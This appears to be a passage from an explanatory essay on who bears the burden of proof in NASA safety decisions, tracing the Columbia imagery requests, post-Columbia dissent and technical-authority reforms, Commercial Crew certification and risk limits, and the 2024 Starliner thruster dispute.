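All three requests effectively ended on the morning of 22 January. Hale had called a military representative, and US Strategic Command had begun looking for suitable cameras. When Austin told Ham about the calls, Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. NASA then cancelled the request, about 90 minutes after making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she hadn't known its members wanted pictures.

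According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". She also worried about how long experiments would have to stop while Columbia was turned to make the wing visible. Managers doubted the pictures would be sharp enough, but nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph.

Some of this was a misunderstanding. Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department rather than the mission's chain of command, so managers saw it as something engineers would like to have. The cancellation was partly a response to Hale's call, but the team took it as a final answer to its own request.

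A manager at United Space Alliance had also told Pam Madera, the team's other co-chair, that the programme would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". The engineers discussed this at their meeting that afternoon and decided that their need was important but that they couldn't show it was mandatory. To show that, they would have had to establish that the damage was probably dangerous, and they wanted the images because they couldn't tell whether it was. When the Board later asked the engineers what "mandatory need" meant, most of them shrugged.

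Rocha then wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his managers. The next day, Barbara Conte of mission operations offered to pursue the request through her own department. Rocha declined, thinking that managers would not change their minds without definitive data.

The managers' mistake was partly that they demanded too much proof. Asking for a photograph is a much smaller step than declaring an emergency, so it should need much less evidence. The engineers could point to an unusually large piece of debris, an unknown point of impact and a model that predicted a hole. That was a good reason to look, even if it didn't prove that the wing had a hole. NASA had looked on weaker evidence before. In 1988, after debris from a booster hit the shuttle Atlantis, Mission Control had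 the crew inspect it the day after launch with a camera on the robotic arm, which Columbia wasn't carrying. Atlantis had lost a tile and may have escaped a burn-through only because a thick aluminium plate happened to be underneath.

### The conclusion of 24 January

When the team presented its results on 24 January, it stressed that it didn't know where the foam had hit and that Crater was being used far outside its tested range. It still concluded that its analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue. One slide mentioned the "conservatism" of the test data in its title but left the warning about the foam's size until the very bottom. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested that a better title would have said the models were irrelevant.

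An hour later, Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarised the results for Ham's team without the slides. He said tile damage could be significant but the thermal analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He also mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" and said one case was still unfinished. Ham asked whether this meant the damage would only require repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the discussion. The night before, Mission Control had told the crew that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

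The engineers had reported that they hadn't shown a danger. By the end of the meeting, the managers had concluded that there wasn't one.

The engineers shared some responsibility for this. They dropped the idea of a slide asking for images. On 26 January, after Boeing analysts had reassured him about the remaining case, Rocha wrote that there was no safety-of-flight issue. The next day, a manager asked him and several colleagues whether they agreed, and they all did, although most of the structural engineers at Johnson Space Center still wanted pictures. Like Thiokol's engineers in 1986, they stopped objecting when they saw they couldn't prove their case.

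The Board found that managers had required engineers to show that the strike was dangerous, reversing the usual requirement to show that a situation is safe. It asked readers to imagine that a manager had instead said, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." Nobody could have proved that without images, so the managers would have needed them as much as the engineers did, and Rocha wouldn't have had to beg for them.

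The rule "hold unless shown safe" can't work the same way in orbit as it does on the ground. Managers can postpone a launch indefinitely, but Columbia's crew could not wait in orbit indefinitely because they would eventually run out of clean air. Putting the burden of proof on the managers would still have forced them to look for damage and for other ways to get the crew home.

### Would the pictures have mattered?

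In July 2003, investigators fired a block of foam at a real carbon-carbon panel at about the speed of the strike on Columbia. It knocked out a hole roughly 16 inches across, though many people at NASA had believed that foam couldn't seriously damage these panels. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that in a strong safety culture, NASA's own safety experts would have had the authority to run such a test.

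At the Board's request, NASA also studied whether it could have saved the crew. In the study's timeline, managers asked for images by the third day of the flight, found them inconclusive and ordered a spacewalk, which revealed the damage on the fifth day. By limiting their activity, the crew could have kept carbon dioxide at tolerable levels until 15 February. NASA was already preparing Atlantis for a launch on 1 March, and by working around the clock it could have had the shuttle ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Four astronauts would have flown it to Columbia and brought the seven crew members across by spacewalk.

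The alternative was a repair in which astronauts would have packed the hole with metal scavenged from the cabin and held it in place with a bag of frozen water. NASA rated this as high risk because it couldn't verify that the patch would survive re-entry.

The Board called the rescue "challenging but feasible". It required a flawless countdown and would have exposed Atlantis to the same foam problem. Managers also had to know about the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, the day NASA cancelled the request. Page's request on the second day left enough time. The two requests on the sixth day probably came too late for the full plan, though a spacewalk ordered at once might have come close. The pictures might not have saved anyone, but Ham was wrong to assume that nothing could be done, and nobody had studied the question before she acted on that assumption.

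### What NASA changed

The Board recommended that NASA make photographing every shuttle in orbit a standard requirement. If pictures are routine, engineers don't have to show that there is damage to get them.

Other recommendations were about who has authority. The shuttle programme controlled its own engineering and paid for much of its own safety oversight, while also being responsible for cost and schedule. Its list of critical parts included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

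The Board compared this with SUBSAFE, which the US Navy set up in 1963 after losing the submarine Thresher. The Navy limited how deep a submarine could go until it had independently recertified the vessel. Programme managers could relax a safety requirement only with approval from both the organisation that owned the requirement and a separate one that checked compliance. In the Navy's related reactor programme, leaders had to examine a decision critically themselves if nobody offered a dissenting view. That programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy's record shows that an organisation can run dangerous machines without letting the people responsible for the schedule waive the safety rules. The same structure might not have saved Columbia, though, because the Navy and NASA differ in size, complexity and mission, as the Board acknowledged.

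The revised rules that NASA (2007) put into effect that March set up technical authorities and protected dissenting opinions. NASA (2013) traced both changes to the Board's report. The three kinds of technical authority cover engineering, safety and health, and NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe their job as independent oversight of programmes. The separation is less strict than in the Navy. Under NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, an engineer who holds this authority within a programme may also be its systems engineering manager, as long as the engineer doesn't have the final say on boards that set or waive certain requirements.

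NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* sets three conditions for a formal dissent. The disagreement must rest on a sound rationale, and the person must judge it important enough for higher management to review and specifically ask for that review. Merely preferring another option doesn't count. The version of the rules that NASA (2024) issued in December was in force for a year and still separated those who run programmes from those responsible for engineering, safety and health. An earlier revision had already renamed the process "Formal Dissent" and added a faster route to senior management.

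These rules would have helped Rocha, because a sound rationale is a much lower standard than a "mandatory need". His argument that the team couldn't judge the damage without pictures would surely have met it. He could also have legitimately gone over his managers' heads. But the process starts only when someone asks for it, and Rocha turned down Conte's offer because he expected to lose. A technical authority can raise a concern without waiting for an engineer to risk his standing. This became important in 2024, when NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should come home in Boeing's Starliner capsule.

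## How did NASA make private companies prove their crew vehicles safe?

After NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it depended on seats in Russia's Soyuz capsules to launch its astronauts. It decided to buy rides from American companies instead. In September 2014 its Commercial Crew Program signed contracts with Boeing, worth up to $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, worth up to $2.6 billion. Each company would design, build, own and operate its own transport system. NASA would be the overseer as well as the customer, because neither company could fly regular crews to the International Space Station until NASA had certified its system.

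A 2018 audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, *NASA Commercial Crew Program*, describes certification as the process by which a company gives NASA evidence that its system meets the requirements. The companies therefore carried the burden of proof, and a company that didn't meet it would not fly.

The contracts were fixed-price, so a company that needed more tests to satisfy a requirement generally had to pay for them. NASA paid when it changed a requirement or wanted something extra. By April 2018 such changes had added about $191 million to Boeing's contract and $91 million to SpaceX's. NASA had also ordered additional parachute testing, for about $27 million from Boeing and $34 million from SpaceX. An overseer with this kind of contract needs to decide carefully at the start what evidence it will require, because it may have to pay for anything it adds later.

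### From requirement to certificate

NASA wrote requirements that mostly set out what a system had to do and how safe it had to be, and it left the design to the company. For example, the *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) required the systems that steer a capsule home to withstand two failures, or one if the backup worked differently from the main system.

A company could sometimes use its own engineering standard instead of NASA's. Under NASA's *Crew Transportation Technical Management Processes* (2015), it had to propose the substitute, and NASA's standard applied unless and until a NASA board approved the change.

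The company then had to plan how it would prove that it met each requirement, and NASA had to approve the plan. The two sides therefore settled much of what would count as proof before anyone had results to defend. Columbia's engineers had no such agreement when they tried to work out what counted as a "mandatory need" for pictures.

For each way its system could hurt people, the company wrote a hazard report describing the hazard, its causes, the controls against it and how the company would check that the controls worked. NASA reviewed these reports in three phases. For example, if a control depended on a part being waterproof, the inspections and tests to confirm this were settled in the second phase, and the company carried them out in the third. A NASA board could withhold approval until the company had finished every check. The board also had to look for dangers that the requirements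 had missed, so meeting every requirement was not automatically enough.

For each requirement, the company also submitted a "verification closure notice" with its evidence for NASA to approve. Boeing had 275 notices and SpaceX had 278, and NASA's safety officials had to approve 89 of each company's. By March 2018, a year after GAO warned of growing schedule pressure, those officials had approved two of Boeing's and none of SpaceX's.

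A company that couldn't meet a requirement could ask NASA for a waiver or another form of relief. It had to explain the request, assess the risk with and without the relief, and describe any measures that reduced the risk. NASA could refuse. If it agreed, it accepted the risk without proof that the system met the requirement. For some requirements on surviving failures, NASA could grant an exception simply because it found the risk acceptable.

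Each company also had to fly its capsule without a crew and then with one. NASA had to approve the test plans. Before the crewed test, NASA reviewed the design and the evidence so far, and it and the company had to agree that the flight was ready. Both formally accepted the risk at a final readiness review. The first astronauts flew on an interim certification because their flight was part of the evidence for the full one.

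After the test flights, the Commercial Crew Program decided whether the system met its requirements and recommended certification to the agency. The NASA associate administrator in charge of human spaceflight chaired the final review and could refuse certification.

The programme's chief safety officer managed safety within the programme's budget and schedule, and was also the independent authority who checked that work. He was due to endorse the recommendation twice, once in each role. The Columbia investigators had criticised this kind of overlap, and GAO asked NASA to end it. NASA has since given the two jobs to different people, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

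NASA kept to the default of withholding certification until a company had shown its vehicle was safe. The contracts had called for certification by 2017, but SpaceX got it in November 2020, and Boeing still didn't have it in August 2025, after technical problems on Starliner's crewed test flight. The delay risked leaving NASA with no way to send astronauts to the space station. As of 2018, its last Soyuz seats were due to run out in November 2019, and its own analysis found there could be a gap of at least nine months before either company was ready. Senior officials said the station couldn't function without an American presence.

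But the delays don't show that NASA was rejecting bad evidence. Both companies had set schedules they themselves called aggressive, and much of the hardware was unfinished. NASA was also slow to process the paperwork, and in 2019 GAO still listed the programme's workload as a reason nobody could predict the certification dates.

### The 1-in-270 requirement

One requirement in the contracts limited the probability of loss of crew, which included permanent disability as well as death, to 1 in 270 per mission. In an interview excerpted by Boing Boing (2011), NASA's Ed Mango said this limit covered the whole mission, while ascent and entry each had a separate limit of 1 in 500. NASA didn't want a company to use a very safe ascent to justify weaker protection during entry.

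No company could measure such a probability before flying, so each had to calculate it. Analysts listed the sequences of events that could kill or disable someone, estimated how likely each was, and combined the estimates into a total with a range of uncertainty. NASA compared the mean of that range with the limit.

By 2017 NASA's requirements document had different numbers. It allowed 1 in 200 for the whole mission and 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined. Since

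1/200 − 1/500 = 0.3%,

a capsule that used up both limits had about a 1 in 333 chance of losing someone because of what happened in orbit.

Time in orbit mattered because a capsule could stay docked for up to 210 days, during which debris might hit it. According to GAO, debris had the largest effect on the total risk. In 2014, after setting the safety requirement, NASA updated its debris model, which made the requirement harder to meet. The risk estimate also depended on whether analysts counted inspections in orbit, in which the station's cameras could look for damage before the crew came home.

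GAO found that four parts of NASA planned to judge the same capsules in four ways:

| Who was judging | Limit | Debris model | Inspections counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | New | Yes |
| Commercial Crew Program office | 1 in 270 | Old | No |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | New for SpaceX, old for Boeing | No |
| Programme's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | No |

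Suppose analysts put a capsule's risk at 1 in 280 with the old debris model and 1 in 190 with the new one, and inspections improve the second figure to 1 in 220. Even if everyone agreed on these facts, the programme office and the agency review would pass the capsule, and the chief safety officer would fail it. The contracting officer would pass it if Boeing had built it but fail it if SpaceX had.

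GAO concluded that the risk NASA was accepting depended on who presented the analysis, and it asked the officials involved to agree on a method before certification. NASA partly agreed. It replied that the programme was accountable for the 1 in 270 figure and would request a waiver if a company missed it, but it didn't say which debris model to use or whether to count inspections. Even NASA's advisers seem to have understood the figure differently. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Reiterates Need for Constancy of Purpose* gives the limit as 1 in 270 when measures such as inspections are counted and 1 in 200 when they aren't.

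The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body that reports to NASA and Congress, expected both companies to miss the limit on loss-of-crew risk for ascent and entry and to struggle to meet the limit for the whole mission. It also warned against treating such numbers as an absolute measure of risk. In August 2019, NASA nevertheless documented that Boeing had met the loss-of-crew requirement in its contract, and in March 2020 it did the same for SpaceX. If the contracts still specified the debris models that the contracting officer had described in 2018, the two companies were assessed with different models.

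The calculation was still useful, because both companies added debris shielding to improve their numbers. The programme manager told GAO that the figure worked best as a design tool. It works less well as a standard of proof, because someone who can choose the inputs after seeing the design can change whether the same capsule passes. The consequence of failing was also unclear. A 2011 safety memo said that a risk above 1 in 150 would trigger a review of whether to terminate the programme, while missing 1 in 270 led only to a waiver request.

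### Fuelling the rocket with the crew aboard

SpaceX wanted to fuel the Falcon 9 rocket with the astronauts already strapped into the capsule, a procedure known as "load-and-go". The company chills its propellants to make them denser and loads them late so they don't warm up before launch.

Thomas Stafford, a former astronaut who chaired one of NASA's advisory committees, objected to the plan on the committee's behalf. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Provisionally Approves SpaceX “Load-and-Go” for Crew Flights* quotes him as saying that the committee unanimously considered the plan "contrary to booster safety criteria" more than 50 years old. Under those criteria, nobody could go near a rocket until it was fully fuelled and stable, and then only a few essential people could approach.

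In September 2016, while NASA was reviewing the plan, a Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad. SpaceX said it was loading propellant at the time (Engadget, 2018). The company traced the explosion to a pressure vessel in which friction or breaking fibres had probably ignited trapped oxygen (Masunaga, 2018, *NASA is almost ready to let SpaceX fuel rockets while astronauts*). SpaceX redesigned the vessel, and NASA began testing how the new version behaved in extreme cold.

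The explosion illustrated Stafford's point, but it didn't settle which procedure was safer. SpaceX argued that its own procedure, load-and-go, might be safer because it shortened the crew's exposure during fuelling. Under the old rule, astronauts and the staff who strap them in have to work next to a fully fuelled rocket. With load-and-go, the staff can leave before fuelling begins, and the astronauts spend the fuelling period in a capsule that can carry them away from an explosion.

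Stafford's committee eventually dropped the matter. *NASA Approves 'Load-and-Go' Fueling for SpaceX Commercial Crew Launches* reports that NASA called the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel its main adviser on commercial crew safety. That panel had also worried about the plan. By May 2018 it had seen a NASA Engineering and Safety Center report that one member, the former shuttle commander Brent Jett, called "an in-depth analysis of the hazards and controls", according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA signs off on SpaceX’s “load-and-go” procedure for crew launches*. The panel concluded that load-and-go was a viable option. Its chair, Patricia Sanders, said only that the risk "could be acceptable" if SpaceX took all the appropriate steps.

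In August 2018, NASA adopted SpaceX's plan as the baseline, subject to final certification (NASA, 2018). Kathy Lueders, manager of the Commercial Crew Program, said her teams had reviewed the ground operations, rocket, escape systems and operating history, and judged that this plan "presents the least risk". SpaceX still had to demonstrate the procedure five times at the launch site, with the equipment in its final crew configuration, before astronauts flew. NASA would then assess the remaining risk.

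Five successful demonstrations are weak evidence that explosions are rare. Even if one fuelling in 50 ended in an explosion, an unacceptable rate, five in a row would still go well about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The demonstrations are better evidence that the final equipment and procedures work together as planned. The evidence that explosions were unlikely had to come mostly from the hazard analysis, the new pressure vessels and the Falcon 9's wider record.

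The burden of proof stayed with SpaceX throughout. Stafford's committee didn't have to show that a rocket would blow up with a crew aboard, the way Thiokol's engineers had felt they had to in 1986. The committee's and the panel's objections led to more analysis and more conditions. NASA later certified SpaceX's system, and the procedure is now routine. On launch day for the later Crew-9 mission, NASA's *Propellant and Liquid Oxygen Loading Begins* listed a stage of liquid-oxygen fuelling about 16 minutes before lift-off.

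### Seeing the work without directing it

NASA chose to look less closely at the companies' crew vehicles than it had at its own. Its engineers distinguish insight, the ability to see a contractor's work, from oversight, which includes the authority to approve or direct it. In the Commercial Crew Program, NASA had a good deal of insight but did not direct the design. The contracts let NASA decide how much it needed to see, but getting that access took longer than NASA or the companies had expected.

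Kennedy (2018) explained in *Balancing Public & Private Partnerships for Future Human Spaceflight* that the arrangement was difficult for NASA's engineers because they had to endorse the safety of a flight without having had the power to approve the design. At design reviews, they could only submit comments for the company to consider. Hazard reports therefore became an important way to force a change, but reviews of those reports came late in the design process. The closure notices cited tests and analyses of varying quality, and NASA's engineers had not always watched the tests. Their endorsement covered only the safety matters on which they had reviewed data.

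An overseer can reject a design without saying how to fix it. When cracks appeared in the turbines of the Falcon 9's engines during development, NASA told SpaceX that the cracks were an unacceptable risk for a crewed flight. SpaceX changed the design, and NASA kept the issue open until the new version could pass its qualification tests without cracking. NASA had to know that the cracks existed and mattered, but not how to build a better turbine.

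That knowledge is harder to get when the developer's evidence looks sound. Boeing's analysis found that part of Starliner's heat shield, once jettisoned, might hit the capsule only if one of two parachutes failed, and that the impact would do no harm. NASA ran its own analysis and found that the part might hit the capsule even if both parachutes worked. If NASA could only have read Boeing's analysis, without running its own, it might well have approved it.

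NASA sometimes needed safety data that belonged to someone other than the vehicle's developer. Starliner's rocket, the Atlas V, came from United Launch Alliance, and NASA worried that it wouldn't get enough information to judge whether the rocket was protected against catastrophic cracking. Agreements between the American and Russian governments also restricted access to data on its Russian-built engine. NASA negotiated ways to see what it needed, but the work was still unfinished in mid-2018.

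Kennedy's warning about looking less closely was based on military and commercial launches in the late 1990s. After the government sharply reduced its technical involvement, five of 25 launches failed within ten months. A review ordered by the president found weaknesses in engineering and risk management, and recommended independent checks of rocket designs. The failures suggest that reduced scrutiny was a factor, but it may not explain all of them, because the government had also changed how it bought launches and some of the rockets were nearing retirement. Close involvement doesn't guarantee safety either. NASA knew the shuttle far better than it knew Dragon or Starliner, and its managers still misjudged the risks from its O-rings and foam.

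The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel argued in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that NASA remains accountable for safety as companies take over more of human spaceflight, and that it must keep control of the development decisions that affect safety. In February 2026, days after presenting the findings of its Starliner investigation, NASA said it was reconsidering when to build a vehicle, when to buy one and when to pay for a service. It was also converting contractor jobs into civil-service posts to rebuild its own technical skills, which would give it more people who could check a company's analysis by doing their own.

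## What happened when NASA and Boeing disagreed about Starliner?

NASA and Boeing expected Starliner's first crewed flight, in June 2024, to supply the last big piece of evidence for its certification. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, and the two organisations disagreed all summer about whether it was safe enough to bring its two astronauts home. NASA sent it back empty in September, and it landed safely.

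NASA appeared to follow the rule "hold unless shown safe" and to overrule Boeing because the company couldn't prove the capsule was safe. But some people who attended the meetings later told investigators they had felt they had to show it was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had felt in 1986.

### Thruster failures on the uncrewed flights

Starliner has a crew module, which returns to Earth, and a service module behind it, which holds most of the propulsion and separates before re-entry. Both have small reaction control thrusters that steer the spacecraft.

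On Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, a clock error made the software mistime the burn that should have put the capsule into the right orbit. The thrusters fired far more than planned, ten of them failed, and the capsule used too much propellant to reach the station. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator since December 2025, described these events in a letter to staff, *Message from Jared Isaacman*. NASA and Boeing formed a joint team to review two software errors and a loss of communication with the ground during the flight, but not the thruster failures.

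During a countdown in August 2021, 13 of the service module's 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut, and Boeing had to replace the module. The second uncrewed flight launched in May 2022 and reached the station, but three thrusters at the rear of the service module failed on the way.

Overwork was a plausible explanation for the failures in 2019 but a poor one for those in 2022, because that flight went mostly to plan. Isaacman wrote that the investigations of the two flights often stopped at the immediate cause, applied a fix, or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. Sometimes they got even the immediate cause wrong.

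Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*, which quotes extensively from the investigation NASA released in 2026. (Qualification is the testing that shows a part works under the conditions it will meet.) NASA still accepted the risk of thruster problems on the crewed flight. The investigators objected that it did so "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and so misdescribed how serious the risk was.

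A test flight is partly meant to find problems, but nobody fully understood why the thrusters had failed, so NASA was accepting a risk of unknown size.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel couldn't work out how anyone had decided to waive the failure-tolerance requirement for the crew module's thrusters, apparently without the flight or qualification data to justify it. The propulsion system was also required to survive two failures during the deorbit burn, which drops the spacecraft out of orbit, but it couldn't. According to the investigators' findings, which SpaceQ (2026) reproduced, this flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch.

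By Isaacman's count, Starliner had already had more than thirty scheduled launch attempts. In a five-year period before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Witnesses told the investigators that managers in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which ran the contract, could succeed only if Starliner launched.

### Losing control near the station

Starliner lifted off on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. As it approached the station, its software shut down five of the service module's thrusters. For a time Starliner could not move forward, and it had only weak control over its pitch and yaw. Wilmore and Williams flew it by hand within 250 metres of the station while the team test-fired the failed thrusters. Four of the five started working again, and Starliner docked.

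Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the safety panel, later said that without some of that control, both docking and returning to Earth might have been uncontrollable (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, said, "We almost did have a really terrible day" (ClickOrlando, 2026, *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight*).

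The investigators praised the decision to continue with the docking. Backing away for another attempt, or returning directly to Earth, could have made the thruster problems worse.

Starliner also leaked helium, which it uses to pressurise the propellant, from seven of the eight helium manifolds in its service module during the mission.

### The dispute over the summer

NASA had planned a mission of eight to 14 days. A few weeks in, Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, told reporters that the plan was still to bring the astronauts back in Starliner. Clark writes that Mark Nappi, Boeing's Starliner manager, regularly appeared to play down the thruster problems at press conferences.

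This optimism had some basis. Most of the service module's failed thrusters had recovered, and engineers were firing them in orbit and testing others on the ground at NASA's White Sands Test Facility in New Mexico. But nobody was sure why the thrusters had failed, and they could fail again between undocking and the deorbit burn, when Starliner would need them.

The 2026 investigation lists several probable causes: some of the oxidiser had vaporised in the lines, a Teflon part in the valves had bulged and restricted the flow, and the guidance software had commanded many firings. If heat had left a valve deformed, a thruster might pass a short test at the dock and still fail under heavier use on the trip home. According to Aerospace America, the root cause of the failures was still unknown in February 2026.

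The NASA investigation, quoted in Roberto (2026), *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, describes the leaders of the Commercial Crew Program and Boeing as consistently ready to accept the risk and undock Starliner, which many people thought premature. The space station programme, the flight operations staff and the technical authorities (NASA's independent safety and engineering overseers) felt that these leaders ignored or undervalued their advice. Someone had to intervene through NASA's formal decision process to get more data analysed before the final decision.

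It wasn't clear who was making the decision. A Boeing-led mission management team met to assess the data, and then a NASA-led control board asked for more analysis. The safety panel found the relationship between the two groups ambiguous.

On 24 August, NASA decided to bring Starliner home without its crew. Stich said in NASA's announcement that the decision came down to "needing a higher level of certainty to perform a crewed return". According to the panel's record of the decision, published in January 2025, the risk from the thrusters was still "uncomfortably high" after about two months of evaluation because nobody could quantify the chance of further failures.

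In August 2024, NASA decided not to fly the crew on Starliner because the risk of thruster failure couldn't be quantified, even though NASA hadn't shown that the thrusters would fail. In the Challenger teleconference, by contrast, Boisjoly's inability to quantify his concern had weakened the case for delaying the launch.

### Why NASA could afford caution

Wilmore and Williams were in no immediate danger on the station. Columbia's crew would have run out of clean air within weeks, but the station could support extra people while NASA looked for another way home. SpaceX's Dragon capsule provided one. The station's managers had already stored Dragon spacesuits aboard for emergencies, and NASA rearranged its crew rotations so that the two could return with the Crew-9 mission. By the time it docked, Starliner had also met the test objectives that required a crew, so the test programme lost little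 by bringing it back empty.

A second vehicle also changes how much evidence the first one needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers are 90% confident the thruster problem is minor and a return in Starliner has a 1 in 500 chance of killing the crew. They think there is a 10% chance that the problem is serious and the risk is 1 in 20. The overall risk is then

(0.9 × 1/500) + (0.1 × 1/20) = 0.68%,

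or about 1 in 147. If a Dragon return has a risk of 1 in 270, NASA should choose Dragon, even though the engineers think Starliner is probably the safer of the two. They don't need to win the argument about whether the thrusters are broken. It is enough that the doubt is large and the alternative is good.

Throughout the summer, managers from NASA and Boeing said that Starliner could carry the astronauts home if they had to evacuate the station. That could be true even if Starliner was not safe enough for a routine return, because in an evacuation the alternative would be staying on a damaged station. But listeners could easily take the managers to mean that it was safe for a routine return too.

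Caution still caused serious problems, though NASA could bear them and recover. The astronauts had packed for a week or two and stayed for more than nine months. The empty return delayed the day when NASA would have two working crew vehicles. It also embarrassed Boeing, whose extra costs on Starliner passed $2 billion in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

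Having an alternative doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The safety panel wrote that it had wondered early in the summer whether NASA would fully assess the Dragon option. Some people told the investigators that several leaders had a background in shuttle operations and might have assumed that accepting the risk of a return was the only real path, as it had been for most shuttle flights.

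### What the empty landing showed

Starliner undocked by itself in September and landed in New Mexico. The panel found that the major systems performed well through undocking, the deorbit burn and landing, which is some evidence for Boeing's position but doesn't prove it.

Like the shuttle's safe landings after foam strikes, Starliner's safe landing is weak evidence that the problem was minor. In the invented example, the capsule would land safely 95% of the time if the thruster problem was serious and 99.8% of the time if it was minor, so one safe landing would lower the chance of a serious problem only from 10% to about 9.6%. NASA could have learned more from the data on how each thruster performed than from the safe landing.

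During the descent, one of the crew module's thrusters also failed to fire, which left no backup on one of the axes it helped to control. The investigators wrote that losing the remaining thruster on that axis would have killed any crew aboard. Their leading theory for the failure was corrosion from an acid that forms when leftover propellant reacts with carbon dioxide.

These thrusters were on the crew module and were separate from the set NASA and Boeing had argued about all summer. The failure-tolerance requirement for them had been waived before launch. The summer's dispute was mostly about whether a known problem would recur, and even a complete answer would not have covered the problem with the crew module's thrusters.

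The safety panel relied a little too much on hindsight when it said the failure confirmed the wisdom of the decision. The decision was sound given what NASA knew in August, and would have been just as sound if every thruster had worked. But an overseer who can't explain one failure has some reason to expect others, and the later failure is good evidence that Starliner's propulsion had problems nobody had found yet.

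### Who had to prove what?

In January 2025, NASA's safety panel praised how the agency had made the decision. It said NASA had "presumed risk, demanding proof that the mission was safe", and had not forced dissenters to prove it was unsafe. It also said that the technical authorities had an appropriate voice and that senior leaders stayed closely engaged. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Praises NASA’s Response To Starliner CFT Anomalies* reported that the panel had praised the process in similar terms the previous autumn.

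The later investigation was much more critical. NASA set up an independent team in February 2025, and the team finished its report that November. NASA released the report on 19 February 2026, with many technical details blacked out. For the sections on organisation and culture, the team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. Some felt that Boeing should have had to prove Starliner was safe, but that NASA had to show it was unsafe instead.

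Some interviewees thought strong personalities at Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program presented data too optimistically, in a way that was closer to lobbying than analysis. One said opposing them felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Another asked why anyone should bother disagreeing, since the person in charge was "driving in one direction". Interviewees recalled yelling in meetings, and one described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in".

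Some of the obstacles were more mundane. The mission management meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case it decided how the crew would return. Technical teams said they didn't have enough time to study the data between meetings. According to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*, interviewees also complained that information was filtered and that questions were dismissed as "too detailed" or "out of scope", with no way to make sure someone addressed them. Under those conditions, an engineer with a sound objection could lose the argument even though no one had refuted it.

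These are perceptions, and the people interviewed may have held grudges. Their accounts don't establish that anyone with authority formally put the burden of proof on the doubters, and the investigators wrote that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout. But a perceived burden matters even if no rule imposes it, because people who believe they must prove danger will keep quiet when they can't. The investigators found that people did stay silent because they thought leaders had already made up their minds.

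The two accounts are partly compatible. The panel had sat in on flight readiness reviews and spoken with senior people, while the investigators also heard from engineers who had spent the summer in the working meetings. The investigators found that things improved later in the mission, after Boeing changed some key staff. It is quite possible that dissenters had to prove Starliner was unsafe in July, and that the final decision-makers went back to requiring proof that it was safe in August.

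The panel said NASA's senior leaders were engaged enough, while Isaacman's letter says they were not. Isaacman was criticising his predecessors and had flown to space twice on Dragon, Starliner's competitor, so his verdict deserves some caution. But the investigators finished their report before he took office, and they too recorded a collective recognition that senior leaders should have done more to get the two sides to engage respectfully.

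### Precourt's distinction

By December 2025 the safety panel had also become more critical. At the public meeting Clark reported on, Precourt said that Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program had signalled all summer that a return in Starliner was expected, while other parts of NASA disagreed.

Precourt contrasted two approaches. In one, the team works "toward proving the Starliner is safe for crew return". In the other, Starliner is "no-go for return", and the main plan is to use another vehicle unless someone learns how to make sure the failures won't recur. He thought that many people believed they were following the first, and that the second would have been more appropriate.

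Both approaches require proof that Starliner is safe, but they differ in what happens by default when a test is inconclusive. If the plan is to return in Starliner while the team works on the proof, the team runs another test and the plan stands in the meantime. If Starliner is barred until shown safe, the default is for the crew to return on Dragon.

The default also affects how people treat an objection. If an engineer says "we still don't understand these thrusters," the team sees an obstacle to its goal under the first approach and a reason for the current plan under the second. Precourt said that many in the workforce believed their sole objective was to find a way to bring the crew back in Starliner. People with that objective may run honest tests and still find it hard to say that the crew shouldn't return in it.

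NASA also faced a deadline, because Starliner had to free a docking port before Crew-9 launched. If a team keeps working toward a proof until the deadline, the alternative may no longer be ready. NASA avoided that by preparing the Dragon option in parallel, which is probably why the confusion over the default did no lasting harm.

An early no-go would have committed NASA to rearranging its crews before the tests were finished, perhaps needlessly, and Boeing would have had to explain publicly why its capsule couldn't carry people. But good test results could have reversed the decision. The tests would still have continued, since NASA needed to know whether Starliner could serve as a lifeboat and leave the station safely.

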